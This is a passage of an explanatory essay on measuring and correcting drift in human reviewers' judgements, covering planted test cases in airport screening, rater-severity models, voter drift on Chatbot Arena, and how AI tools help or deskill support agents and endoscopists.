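A manager who looked only at accuracy would see a ten-point improvement, although the team now misses 37% of bad cases instead of 20%. The reviewers would probably also miss more of the bad cases in the anchor set, even though those cases had not changed. The manager should therefore report hits and false alarms separately for the anchor set, especially because d′ can change with the threshold, as Sterchi and colleagues found with airport screeners.

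Having several people judge each case doesn't always help. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) analyses experiments in which students looked for cancerous blood cells. When only 10% of the cells were cancerous, individual students missed 51% of them on average, and majority votes of seven students missed even more. If most people make the same mistake, adding more people makes a wrong majority more likely.

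Caruso and colleagues found that the shift was larger when people learned after every case whether they had been right, presumably because this kept reminding them how rare the targets were. Without such feedback, the threshold sometimes moves the other way, and people widen their definition of a rare category. *When experience does not promote expertise* describes a study in which people sorted dots into blue and purple. As blue dots became rarer, people started calling some of the purple ones blue.

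Deciding whether a chatbot's answer is manipulative is probably more like sorting ambiguous colours than looking for a gun, and reviewers may never learn whether they judged correctly. A team might therefore start flagging milder answers as the worst ones disappear. A manager can't safely assume which way the team's threshold will move, so the manager has to measure it.

Another explanation for the misses is mind wandering. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for a letter and asked them after a quarter of the trials whether they had been thinking about something else. In most of the analyses, mind wandering explained the misses better than rarity did. Mind wandering also went with more false alarms, so it should reduce d′, but Caruso and colleagues found no reliable reduction. Dewis and colleagues conclude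 that rarity probably has some direct effect as well.

### Planted tests at airports

Airports have long mixed test cases into ordinary work, a technique called threat image projection (TIP). The idea is older than airport screening. Schwaninger and Wales's *One year later* traces its principles to a 1964 discussion of radar monitors and industrial inspectors. Route Fifty's *Is that a gun or just a security test?* (2000) reported that the US aviation regulator was planning to collect every screener's responses on Zip disks every three months.

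Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, studied TIP for cabin baggage at an international airport in Europe, where it worked as follows:

1. The airport kept a library of about 1,000 X-ray images of bombs, guns, knives and other threats for each type of X-ray machine.
2. While a screener inspected passengers' bags, the software added a randomly chosen threat, in a random position, to 2.9% of the bag images.
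3. A screener who suspected a threat pressed a button, and the software immediately showed whether it had planted one.
4. If it had, the screener inspected the bag again without the planted image. If it hadn't, staff searched the bag.
5. The software recorded each planted threat as a hit or a miss.

Airports often calculate each screener's hit rate every six months. Under EU rules, screeners whose rate is too low must have more training and pass a test before they resume screening.

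Buser and colleagues analysed about 1.2 million planted images shown to 728 screeners over four years, along with the results of 1,184 covert tests in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners whose hit rate on planted images was one standard deviation higher had almost 50% higher odds of passing a covert test. But screeners found a smaller share of the items in covert tests (79%) than of the planted images, so the planted images were better for comparing screeners than for estimating how many real threats they would catch.

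The average TIP hit rate rose over the four years. The screeners may have become more skilled, the airport may have hired better ones, or the screeners may have become familiar with the images. The airport replaced at least 10% of the images each year, and each threat appeared in the library from four angles, so a long-serving screener would have seen many of the same objects repeatedly. Buser and colleagues could not separate skill from familiarity. To do so, an airport could compare screeners' hit rates on new and old images of similar difficulty.

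As scores approached the maximum, they also became less useful for telling screeners apart. In the first half-year, 93 planted images per screener were enough for a reliability of 0.7, meaning 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between screeners. By the last half-year, reaching the same reliability took 189 images. Buser and colleagues recommend replacing the easiest images when the average hit rate nears 90%.

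The way a system plants threats also affects reliability. *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance* (Hofer and Schwaninger, 2005) compared cabin baggage with hold baggage. The cabin system added threats to random passengers' bags, and after seven months the correlation between screeners' hit rates on odd and even days was only 0.33. The hold system used complete images of bags that experts had prepared in advance, and the correlation was 0.70 after one month. The hold images were also harder, so the scores were further from the maximum. This is a reason for an oversight team to plant whole conversations instead of inserting a harmful sentence into whatever conversation comes next.

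The hold system also included harmless bags, so Hofer and Schwaninger could measure false alarms properly. With the cabin system, they could not tell whether a screener had raised a false alarm or found a real prohibited item.

Planted cases may also be easy to recognise. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, asked 51 screeners to rate 600 TIP images. The screeners judged 34% unrealistic, either because the threat was in a physically odd position or because no attacker would have put it there, as with a gun on top of a small purse. They judged 65% unrealistic when the threat was among loose items in a tray, but 8% when it was inside a bag. An oversight team's anchor cases could have the same problem if, for example, they mention a product that no longer exists.

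Supervisors can also change the test. Rapiscan's *Threat Image Projection*, a manufacturer's information sheet, lists settings for how often the software inserts a threat image, how long screeners have to respond, and which images it uses. Anyone comparing hit rates from two periods needs a record of these settings.

### When the test changes performance

One purpose of TIP is to make threats seem less rare, so that screeners miss fewer of them. If that works, the planted cases affect the performance they are supposed to measure.

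*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which students searched for a letter among similar shapes. In the first experiment, 10% of the 250 real trials contained the target, a T among Ls. Adding 50 planted trials that always contained a T, with feedback after each one, raised the hit rate on the real trials without increasing false alarms.

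The other three experiments had two targets, T and O. When the researchers planted only one, detection of the other didn't improve. In the third experiment, 80% of the planted trials contained one letter and 20% the other, and the overall hit rate on real trials rose from 68.0% to 75.6%. Eye tracking showed that the students looked first at shapes that resembled the letter they had seen more often in planted trials, but didn't inspect more shapes before giving up.

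The fourth experiment tested whether feedback was necessary. Planting targets raised the hit rate from 68.7% to 74.4% overall, and the gain was not significantly smaller for students who got no feedback. Becker and colleagues concluded that planted trials work mainly by making the target seem more common. This also explains why feedback can help here but worsen the low-prevalence effect in Caruso and colleagues' analysis. Feedback given only on planted targets makes targets seem common, while feedback on every trial keeps showing people that they are rare.

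People may respond differently in real work than in a letter search, where they almost never mistake an L for a T. Epping and colleagues ran a field experiment with 290 people on DiagnosUs, a platform for labelling medical images. A third of the images were known-answer cases with feedback, and the rest were the real work, of which 20% showed cancerous cells. When 20% of the known-answer cases were also cancerous, people missed about 35% to 40% of the cancerous cells in the real work. When half of the known-answer cases were cancerous, people missed fewer but mislabelled more healthy cells as cancerous.

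Oversight work often involves ambiguous cases, so planting more bad ones will probably increase both hits and false alarms. Even a few planted cases can more than double the share of bad cases that reviewers see. If 2% of a team's ordinary cases are bad, and the manager replaces one case in 20 with an anchor case, and half of the anchor cases are bad, that share rises to 4.4%.

A manager who introduces an anchor set of planted cases in the second quarter can't simply compare that quarter's hit rate with the first quarter's, because some of the gain may last only while cases are being planted and may not extend to harms the set leaves out. Keeping the number of planted cases, the share of bad ones and the feedback the same every quarter makes later comparisons fairer. To find out how much planting cases changes performance, the manager can give them to a random half of the team and have experts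 recheck a sample of both halves' ordinary work.

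## When reviewers' standards change

The six stayers on the ten-person team scored 82% on anchor cases in the first quarter and 84% in the second, without software both times. If half of those cases are bad, at least two different changes in the reviewers would produce exactly that gain:

| Explanation | Hits | False alarms | Discrimination d′ | Threshold c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better discrimination | 82% → 84% | 18% → 16% | 1.83 → 1.99 | 0 → 0 |
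| Lower threshold | 72% → 84% | 8% → 16% | 1.99 → 1.99 | 0.41 → 0 |

In the second row, the reviewers simply flag more readily, which happens to raise their accuracy with this mix of cases. Separate rates for hits and false alarms show which row applies. Suppose the team's records match the first row, so the two points come from learning.

This check depends on settled answers, which many judgements don't have. Suppose a grader rates the helpfulness of a chatbot's responses on a seven-point scale, and the average rating falls from 5.2 to 4.9. The responses may have got worse or the grader may have become stricter, and we can't tell which from the ratings alone.

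### Severity as a number

Examination boards have the same problem with essays and speaking tests. Their usual tool is the many-facet Rasch model, which gives a number to each influence on a score, including the person who awards it:

log-odds of a higher score = quality − task difficulty − reviewer severity

The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the chance of the higher score divided by the chance of the lower one. For a scale with several points, the model that Uto (2020), in *Accuracy of performance-test linking based on a many-facet Rasch model*, describes comes to:

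ln(Pₖ / Pₖ₋₁) = v − b − s − dₖ

Here Pₖ is the probability of a score of k, v is the quality of the work, b is the difficulty of the task and s is the reviewer's severity. dₖ is how hard it is to get from a score of k − 1 to k.

Suppose graders pass or fail each answer, and one answer's quality exceeds the difficulty of its prompt by 1. A grader with a severity of 0 passes it 73% of the time, one with a severity of 1 passes it 50% of the time, and one with a severity of 2 passes it 27% of the time.

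Severity is different from skill. A grader who always gives one point less than a colleague ranks the answers in the same order, and a manager can correct the difference by adding a point. Random scatter in a grader's scores does more harm because nobody can subtract it. Zupanc and Štrumbelj (2018), in *A Bayesian hierarchical latent trait model for estimating rater bias and reliability*, separated severity from random scatter in the scores of 38,910 essays from Slovenia's school-leaving exam. Each essay received scores out of 50 from two of the 221 teachers who served as raters.

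Zupanc and Štrumbelj estimated that half of the final scores were off by at least 2 points and a tenth by at least 5. Correcting for each teacher's severity would have reduced those figures only to 1.5 and 4 points, so most of the error was scatter. When there are no settled answers, less scatter is probably the best available evidence of greater skill, though it is imperfect because reviewers who copy one another's habits will also produce less scattered scores.

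### Severity that moves

In the basic model, each reviewer has one fixed severity. *A Bayesian many-facet Rasch model with Markov modeling for rater severity drift* (Uto, 2022) compares ways to let severity change over time. The simplest adds one term per period for the whole group, which can show that reviewers became stricter on average but not which ones did. A more detailed version estimates a separate severity for each reviewer in each period, but these estimates will be noisy if each reviewer scores only a few cases per period.

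Uto's own version assumes that people's standards usually change gradually:

severity now ~ Normal(severity last period, σ)

Each reviewer's severity starts from its previous value and changes by a random amount, whose typical size is σ. Every reviewer has their own σ, which is larger for those whose severity is more erratic. If a reviewer scores only 20 answers one week, the estimate for that week depends heavily on the estimate for the week before. A sudden change, such as a reviewer's reaction to a new instruction, may therefore look smaller than it was.

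Individual severity can be fairly persistent. Teachers' severities in any two years of the Slovenian exam had a correlation of 0.37 to 0.55, although the essay topic changed every year. Zupanc and Štrumbelj also found no discernible drift in severity as teachers gained years of service.

But they defined severity relative to the group, by making the teachers' biases add up to zero. If all the teachers had become two points stricter, the model's estimates of essay quality would have fallen by two points. The average score stayed between 29.9 and 30.6 in all five years. This could mean that neither the teachers' standards nor the pupils' work changed, or that the pupils improved while the teachers became stricter.

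### Why reviewers must share cases

If Ana gives Monday's answers an average of 5 and Ben gives Tuesday's an average of 4, either Ben is stricter or Tuesday's answers were worse. But if they both score the same 25 answers and Ben's average is one point lower, the difference must come from the reviewers.

A manager can also compare two reviewers through a chain of shared cases. If Ana shares cases with Ben, and Ben shares others with Chloe, the manager can estimate the gap between Ana's and Chloe's scores by adding the two gaps. Each link adds error to the estimate. If the difference between two reviewers' scores varies from case to case with a standard deviation of 1 point, 25 shared cases give an estimate of their average gap with a standard error of 0.2 points. A chain of four such links has a standard error of 0.4 points.

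On the ten-person team, the leavers and joiners never worked in the same quarter, so we can compare them only through the stayers. Suppose the leavers graded 0.4 points more strictly than the stayers in the first quarter, and the joiners graded 0.3 points more leniently than the stayers in the second. The joiners then appear to be 0.7 points more lenient than the people they replaced. That is correct only if the stayers' standards did not change. If the stayers had become 0.5 points stricter between the two quarters, the real difference would be 0.2 points.

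Uto simulated pairs of exams with different candidates and some shared raters and tasks to find how much overlap is enough to link the exams accurately. A link counted as accurate if the errors were about as small as they would be if both exams drew candidates, raters and tasks from the same populations.

| Second exam | Shared raters plus shared tasks needed |
|---|---|
| 100 candidates, 10 raters, everyone scores everything | about 3 |
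| 100 candidates, 10 raters, two score each piece of work | about 6 |
| 1,000 candidates, 20 raters, two score each piece of work | about 12 |

An older rule of thumb is to have five of each. A large oversight team is like the bottom row, since only one or two of its many reviewers see each case, so it should plan for plenty of overlap.

Uto then let about half of the shared raters and tasks change slightly between the exams, and linking the exams accurately required one or two more of them. This is reassuring about individual drift, but the simulated changes averaged zero, with some raters becoming stricter and others more lenient. Extra raters help because such changes cancel out. If all the shared raters become stricter together, adding more of them makes the estimate more precise but does not remove the bias.

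A manager can at least spot a reviewer whose standards change when the others' don't. If a chatbot's answers got 0.1 points worse by the scores of five reviewers who stayed, but 0.6 points worse by the sixth's, the sixth reviewer's standards have probably changed, and the manager can leave that person out of the link. Shared tasks need the same check, because a prompt about current events may become harder to answer well as it ages.

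### A flat score that hid an improvement

In *Reliability of AI Agents*, Zhang and Esposito (2026) show how much a change of reviewers can hide. They studied Zara, an AI agent that interviews job applicants by video for micro1, a company that vets people for AI training and other remote work. From March to August 2026, micro1's reviewers scored 2,611 recorded interviews in 14 batches. They scored each interview in nine areas, including pauses, coherence and frozen video, and Zhang and Esposito averaged these scores into one index.

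Reviewer A scored part of every batch and worked alone until 21 May. Reviewer B then joined and took roughly half of each batch. (A third reviewer scored 47 recordings from a single batch.) Within the same batches, B's scores averaged 0.79 standard deviations below A's. Zhang and Esposito used a simpler relative of the Rasch model:

score = agent's reliability in that batch − reviewer's severity + noise

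The trend in the index depended on whether they allowed for severity:

| Scores | Change per month, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Raw, all reviewers | 0.002 |
| Adjusted for reviewers' severity | 0.102 |
| Reviewer A's alone | 0.124 |

The raw average stayed about the same between 9 May and 10 August because two changes nearly cancelled. The adjusted index rose by 0.48, but B scored 43% of the recordings on 10 August, and B's severity of 0.79 standard deviations lowered that batch's average by 0.43 × 0.79 = 0.34 standard deviations. This is another composition effect, but here the reviewers differ in severity instead of accuracy.

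Knowing who scored a recording helped predict its score far more than knowing when the interview took place. The batch explained 1.4% of the variation in scores between recordings, and adding the reviewer raised that to 16.2%.

B was stricter than A about some problems but not others. The gap was 1.40 standard deviations for pauses before the agent replied but close to zero for frozen video. Within the same batches, B reported critical failures 2.2 percentage points less often than A. Reviewers may differ most over matters of degree, such as how long a pause is too long, and agree about clear-cut events. A team whose form has several parts should therefore estimate reviewers' severity separately for each part.

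Zhang and Esposito wanted to measure the agent, so they estimated reviewers' severity only to remove its effect. A manager who wants to measure reviewers can fit the same equation and keep the severity terms, which show how strict each reviewer is compared with the others. The batch terms absorb changes in the agent. With enough overlap, the manager can re-estimate severity every quarter and see whose standards have moved relative to the rest. The estimates don't show whose standards are right. B may have been too harsh about pauses, or A may have stopped noticing them.

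The study effectively has only two reviewers, so it also can't show how much reviewers in general differ. The two seem to have divided the batches between them instead of scoring the same recordings, since B's 188 recordings and A's 147 in the largest batch add up to all 335. The comparison is then fair only if neither received worse interviews than the other, and the recordings include no information about the candidates that could confirm this.

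The gap also varied between batches, from 0.53 to 0.90, which is more than chance would easily explain. On 1 June, the gap was 0.53 and B scored about half the batch, so adjusting B's scores by 0.79 makes the agent look about 0.13 standard deviations better that day than A's own scores do. Errors of this size matter little for a trend over five months, but they could mislead a manager who acts on a single batch.

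The most serious weakness is that Zhang and Esposito could not test their assumption that A and B did not both become more lenient. If both relaxed by 0.1 standard deviations a month, that would account for nearly all of the agent's measured improvement. Looking only at A's scores doesn't help, because A could have relaxed too.

Complaints from candidates offer some outside evidence that the agent really improved. Support tickets about interviews fell by about 10% a month relative to tickets about technical problems. However, the candidates also changed over the summer, with fewer arriving through referrals, and most people who have a bad interview may never file a ticket.

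### Harsher votes on unchanged chatbots

In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) found shared drift among visitors to Chatbot Arena, a public website for comparing AI models. A visitor types a request, gets answers from two unnamed models, and votes for one of them, a tie or "both are bad". The site reveals the models' names only after the vote.

Chen and colleagues kept only pairs of "frozen" models, meaning dated versions that vendors describe as fixed, or models whose published weights don't change. This left 1,260,967 votes on 2,231 pairs between May 2023 and August 2024. They compared each pair only with itself and found that the share of "both are bad" votes, which averaged 17.1%, rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. Fourteen pairs had at least 50 votes in mid-2023 and at least 50 in 2024. The share rose in all 14, and from 15.5% to 23.3% overall.

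As with Zara, the raw figures didn't show this. The rejection rate across the whole site barely changed, from 19.4% in the first month to 20.6% in the last, because much better models offset the harsher voting. A typical model from August 2024 would have scored about 78% against a typical one from May 2023.

Voters' preferences between the two answers were steadier. When they chose a winner, they picked the stronger model about two-thirds of the time, and this share had no trend in 2024 (0.00 points a month, with a standard error of 0.13). It fell in 2023, when there were far fewer votes. A team that compares answers over long periods may therefore get more stable results by asking reviewers which answer is better rather than whether each is acceptable.

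Chen and colleagues then looked at whether the voters had changed their minds or the site had simply attracted tougher ones:

| Comparison, always within the same pair of models | Rise in "both are bad", points per month | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| All votes | 1.71 | 0.18 |
| Same voter over time | 1.90 | 0.13 |
| Same voter judging the same pair at least a month apart | 2.30 | 0.68 |
| Voters' first recorded votes, by month of arrival | 1.25 | 0.13 |

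The second and third rows suggest that individuals became harsher. The last row suggests that newcomers were also harsher from the start, but it compares people with the same tenure at different dates, so it can't separate the effect of the date from differences between cohorts. If the same happens on oversight teams, a vendor can't restore last year's standard by hiring new people, because they will have been using better chatbots at home.

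The evidence about individuals is weaker than it looks in the table, because the site identified voters by network address. Everyone in an office or a university can share one address, and one person can have several. If different people voted from the same address in different months, the "same voter" could become harsher even if no individual did. A "first vote" may come from a regular visitor on a new connection. The third row is also based on only 1,292 addresses. None of this affects the first row, which doesn't depend on knowing who voted.

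Harder requests could also explain some of the rise. The log contains no text, so Chen and colleagues relied on labels for language, difficulty and subject. Adjusting for these labels and for conversation length reduced the rise only from 1.71 to 1.57 points a month, and for easy, single-message requests in English the rise was still 1.30 points. They also checked for jumps when the website changed. The share still rose between those changes, by 1.03 to 2.61 points a month depending on how finely they divided the period.

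Voters did not become harsher immediately after seeing a strong model. This is consistent with standards that rise slowly, but average model quality on the site rose almost linearly over time, so we can't tell from the data whether better models caused the change. Arena's voters were also volunteers with no written rules, so trained reviewers with a detailed policy may drift less.

### Higher standards or sharper eyes

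If a voter rejects both answers when neither seems good enough, rejections will rise when the voter demands more or notices more flaws in answers of the same quality. An oversight team's manager would regard the first change as standard drift and the second as a gain in skill. Chen and colleagues call both "pickier" because the two can't be told apart from the votes.

The steady preference for the stronger model weakly suggests that voters mainly raised their standards, because if they had become better at judging answers, they should also have picked the better one more often. The evidence is weak because as voters reject more pairs outright, fewer comparisons produce a winner, and those that remain may be easier or harder than those that dropped out.

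Answers with known flaws would give a clearer result, as Chen and colleagues suggest. An oversight team could save a set of sound answers and a set with errors nobody disputes, such as a wrong date or an incorrect sum. If reviewers later reject more of both sets and d′ stays the same, only their threshold has changed. If they reject more of the flawed answers but no more of the sound ones, they have become better at spotting errors.

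This measures only how well reviewers catch the kinds of flaw in the set. They may get better at catching wrong dates while their standard for what counts as a rude answer changes.

### Correcting with frozen references

Because the drift on Arena affected nearly all models, Chen and colleagues could estimate it from some and remove it from others. They took 18 frozen models with at least 10,000 votes each and did the following for each one:

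1. They set aside all the votes on pairs that included the model.
2. From the remaining frozen pairs, they estimated how much the share of "both are bad" votes had changed in each month.
3. They subtracted that change from the votes they had set aside.
4. They measured what was left of the trend.

Before the correction, 17 of the 18 models seemed to be getting significantly worse, and rejections rose by an average of 1.40 points a month. After the correction, the average rise was 0.19 points a month. Three models still had a significant rise and one had a significant fall, so most, but not all, of the drift was shared across models.

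An oversight team can do the same arithmetic. Suppose graders reject 20% of a developer's new answers in January and 24% in June. They also grade saved answers from an old model, mixed in with the new ones, and their rejection rate for those rises from 15% to 22%. Stricter grading therefore added about seven points, so the developer's answers improved: by January's standard, their rejection rate fell by about three points. Subtracting percentages works only when the rates are moderate and similar. Otherwise, subtracting log-odds is safer.

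In a study of the graders themselves, the result is the seven points, which estimate how far the group's standard has moved. Shared cases within a quarter and comparisons between colleagues can't show that change.

Frozen models on Arena still answered new requests every month. A team can instead keep the whole case the same by saving each request along with its answer, as in an anchor set.

Removing drift is sometimes a mistake. If users now need more from a chatbot, graders who still apply January's standard will approve answers that disappoint those users. Chen and colleagues recommend reporting two scores, one based on the current standard and one based on a fixed standard.

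### Hidden repeats

A small team can detect drift by giving reviewers cases they have judged before, without telling them. Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues (2026) did this in *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, a study of prose in language-technology research. Two annotators read 1,000 uses of "rather than" in research papers and marked the ones that annoyed them, a task that could have no answer key. In each of two batches, 40 early items reappeared later under new identifiers.

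One annotator gave repeated items the same label 76% of the time, and the other did so 84% of the time. They agreed on each other's items 74% of the time. Few repeats moved into or out of "annoying", but there were other signs of drift that a simple rate of self-agreement would not have revealed. All four uses from 2019 papers that annoyed the first annotator were in the second batch. That annotator also marked 11.5% of uses from 2026 papers as annoying in the two main batches and 17.9% in a set labelled later, and reported becoming more sensitive to the phrase.

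To detect drift, a manager has to count the changes in each direction, because random inconsistency produces about as many changes towards severity as away from it. If a reviewer changes 19 of 80 repeated judgements, a roughly even split suggests noise. A split of 14 to 5 would mean a net shift of 11 percentage points, but chance alone produces a split at least that uneven about 6% of the time. Eighty repeats are therefore enough to detect only a large drift.

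It would be better to have six reviewers who stayed on the team each judge 50 cases a second time. If they changed a fifth of their 300 judgements, a net shift of about six percentage points would be distinguishable from chance, provided the changes were independent. The repeated cases should come from the previous quarter, because a change that takes months won't show up in cases from earlier the same week. The longer gap also gives reviewers time to forget their first answers, though some will remember striking cases.

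Having reviewers judge the same work again can reveal a drift that everyone shares, because it compares each reviewer's new judgement with their earlier one rather than with a colleague's. It can't show whether the new judgement is better, so the manager also needs work with known flaws, or experts who assess both judgements without knowing which came first.

### Could stress shift a whole team?

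Shared working conditions could cause reviewers' standards to drift together. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that sustained stress or distressing material may change which chatbot answers reviewers prefer. Reviewers under the same strain might shift in the same direction and so continue to agree with one another.

Collecting more ratings would not remove such a bias. Suppose rested reviewers prefer the more comforting of two answers 50% of the time and stressed reviewers 60%. If stressed reviewers supply 40% of the ratings, the overall preference will settle at 54% as the developer collects more. A model trained on these ratings would learn a preference that comes partly from the reviewers' working conditions.

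This is a hypothesis. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk offer five testable predictions and a plan for auditing public models, but they acknowledge that most public evidence of strain comes from content moderators, with much less from people who rank chatbot answers. Auditing finished models would also test the idea only indirectly, since many other things shape how a chatbot writes. A vendor could test it more directly by randomly assigning reviewers to a week of either distressing or ordinary cases, then giving both groups the same saved pairs of answers to compare. The reviewers would need to consent and receive the support such work requires.

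## When the tools change

Between the two quarters, the six stayers on the ten-person team improved by two percentage points, but harder cases lowered their accuracy by four. With those two changes alone, they would have scored 80% in the second quarter. They scored 83% because the vendor had also given the team AI software that highlights suspicious passages and suggests a verdict.

The manager measured the software's help by withholding it. Besides the usual 100 known-answer cases, each stayer judged another 100 from the same quarter with the software switched off, and chance decided which cases went into which set. The stayers got 83% right with the software and 80% without it, so it added three points. That completes the account of their one-point gain:

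| Conditions | Stayers' accuracy | Change | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter's cases, no software | 82% | | |
| Equally hard cases a quarter later, no software | 84% | +2 | Learning |
| Second quarter's cases, no software | 80% | −4 | Harder cases |
| Second quarter's cases, with software | 83% | +3 | Software |

Adding one point from the joiners and two from the departures gives the team's full rise from 80% to 84%.

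The three-point gain attributed to the software is about as uncertain as the other two steps, so it could be due to chance. An error in one step also affects the next. If bad luck lowered the unassisted score of 80% by a point, the manager has overstated both the harm from harder cases and the help from the software by a point.

The order of the steps can also change the amount attributed to each factor, though not the total. Suppose the software would have added only two points on cases as hard as the first quarter's. Counting the software before the harder cases would then give +2 for learning, +2 for software and −3 for harder cases. A manager should therefore choose the order before seeing the results.

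Software can also inflate the joiners' contribution. The joiners averaged 85.5% with the software, 2.5 points more than the stayers. If the joiners would score 80.5% without it and the stayers 80%, the joiners' contribution to the team's rise falls from 1 point to 0.4 × (80.5 − 80) = 0.2 points. The other 0.8 points, which looked like the result of good recruitment, would come from the software helping joiners more than stayers.

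### Help, learning and reliance

A tool helps a reviewer judge the case on the screen. The reviewer may also learn from it and later do better without it, or come to rely on it and lose skill through lack of practice. In symbols, with θ for unassisted skill and h for help, as before:

assisted score = θ + h

change in θ = ordinary practice + learning from the tool − loss through reliance

Assisted scores alone can't separate these effects. Suppose three teams all scored 80% before they got a tool and all score 86% with it six months later:

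| | Unassisted score now | Help from the tool | Assisted score now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team A | 80% | +6 | 86% |
| Team B | 84% | +2 | 86% |
| Team C | 75% | +11 | 86% |

Team B has learned, while Team C has become worse at the job and depends on its software. The difference will matter when the software fails, or when a new kind of harm appears that the software can't detect.

Withholding the tool at random distinguishes the three teams, but the result has to be interpreted carefully. On Team C, the tool's measured effect is 11 points, but the team is only six points better than before because the other five points make up for skill it has lost.

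Withholding the tool also can't tell the manager why unassisted skill changed, because everyone has used it. The manager needs a comparison with people who did the same work over the same period without the tool. Even then, the difference between the groups is what the tool taught people minus what it made them forget, so a result of zero could mean that the tool did nothing or that the two effects cancelled out. The ten-person team had no such comparison group, so its stayers' two-point gain combines the effect of a quarter's practice with whatever the software taught them or made them forget.

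### Support agents during outages

The best evidence that people at work can learn from an AI tool comes from customer support. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) studied 5,172 agents who answered small businesses' questions about software. The tool, built on OpenAI's GPT-3, suggested replies during chats, and agents could use, edit or ignore them.

Agents got access to the tool after a three-hour training session. Only two people ran these sessions, so colleagues on the same team started at different times. On the average team, 5% of agents had the tool in October 2020 and 70% had it in January 2021, so the researchers could compare agents who had the tool with agents who were still waiting for it in the same month.

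Comparing users with non-users would have exaggerated the benefit. Agents with the tool resolved 2.5 problems an hour, while those who never got it resolved 1.7, but the users were already resolving 2.0 before they started using it. With controls for month and location, the tool seemed to raise output by 24%. When the researchers also compared each agent with their own earlier record and accounted for tenure, the gain was 15%.

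New agents gained the most. Those who had the tool from the start reached 2.5 resolutions an hour within two months, which took others eight to ten months. Agents with more than a year's tenure gained nothing on this measure, and the quality of their work fell slightly. The tool also reduced departures, mainly among newer agents, so it had a composition effect too.

To find out whether the new agents were learning faster or the software was doing more of the work, Brynjolfsson and colleagues looked at software outages, which lasted from a few minutes to a few hours. During one in September 2020, an engineer's load test crashed the system, and the share of chats without suggestions rose from its usual 30–40% to almost 100%.

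During outages, agents who had been using the tool still finished chats about 15% to 25% faster than before they got it. They were barely faster after one month of access, but clearly faster after three. The gain appeared only among agents who had followed the tool's suggestions closely from the start; those who had mostly ignored them were no faster, even after months of access.

This last result makes ordinary practice a less likely explanation, because the agents who ignored the suggestions had been practising too. However, people who follow suggestions may also learn quickly from anything.

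The size of the gain is doubtful. While the tool was working, chats were only 10% to 15% shorter than before, so if the outage figures were right, agents worked faster without suggestions than with them. Outages were rare, so the estimates are noisy, and customers may have had simpler problems during them. The figures also measure only speed. The company's data didn't show which chats ended in a solution, so agents might have learned to finish sooner without learning to solve more problems. This is encouraging evidence that an oversight team could become faster, but very weak evidence about its judgement.

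### Endoscopists on days without AI

A well-known study of doctors suggests the opposite. In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres that introduced AI for spotting these growths in late 2021 (*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*). From then on, the software turned on or off automatically depending on the date.

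The researchers compared about three months before the centres introduced the new system with about three months after. They excluded each centre's first 100 examinations with the system and any endoscopist who hadn't worked in both periods, so everyone in the comparison was a stayer.

| Examinations | Number | Share that found an adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 795 | 28.4% |
| After AI, on days without it | 648 | 22.4% |
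| After AI, on days with it | 734 | 25.3% |

Unassisted detection fell by 6.0 points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5). Even with AI, the doctors found adenomas in a smaller share of patients than they had before its introduction, although chance could explain that gap. A hospital that compared only the last two rows would conclude that AI raised detection by about three points. If the fall in unassisted detection reflects lost skill, these endoscopists resemble Team C.

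Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the same problem may have exaggerated the benefit of AI in earlier randomised trials, if doctors in the unassisted group had become used to working with AI. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, replies that this is hard to support without checking whether the doctors in each trial had used AI before.

The main objection to the study is that much else changed when doctors started using the AI. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, pointed out that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, so tired or hurried doctors could have missed more growths. Osmani also noted that new technology often brings new procedures, and doubted that doctors with an average of 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three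 months; they may have just changed their habits.

The patients changed too. Poland suspended its bowel-screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more people from their waiting lists. The later patients were slightly younger, which should lower detection, and more of them were men, which should raise it. After adjusting for age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower after AI was introduced. But the records didn't give the reason for the examination for more than a third of patients, and Zhou notes that they also didn't show how long doctors spent looking.

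These objections are serious because no one knows how many of the patients actually had adenomas. Like the share of conversations that a reviewer flags, the detection rate falls if the people looking get worse or if there is less to find. A drop in the number of patients with adenomas would lower detection on days with AI and days without it, and both rates were below the earlier one. An oversight team would settle this by reviewing the same anchor cases every quarter, but a hospital can't leave adenomas untreated in order to examine the same patients again.

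Budzyń and colleagues had anticipated several of these points. They argued that the doctors' skill was unlikely to have changed for unrelated reasons, because the comparison was short and the doctors were so experienced. They also acknowledged that regression to the mean might explain the large falls at the two centres with the highest starting rates. In a reply to letters in the journal, they called the work hypothesis-generating and asked for trials with proper control groups.

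One of those letters, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues, 2025), sensibly recommends that hospitals record performance with and without AI as separate indicators and schedule regular practice with the AI off. It also argues that losing some unassisted skill isn't always harmful, because doctors may redirect their attention to parts of the job that the software doesn't do. An oversight team could also accept some loss of skill to free attention for other work, provided it kept enough skill to notice when the software was wrong.

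### What happened after the AI was gone

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a later trial that followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with AI. The trial measured how often they found a polyp at least 5 mm across. Among the seven less experienced doctors, this rate rose from 31.9% before AI to 39.5% with it, then fell to 36.3% after it was removed.

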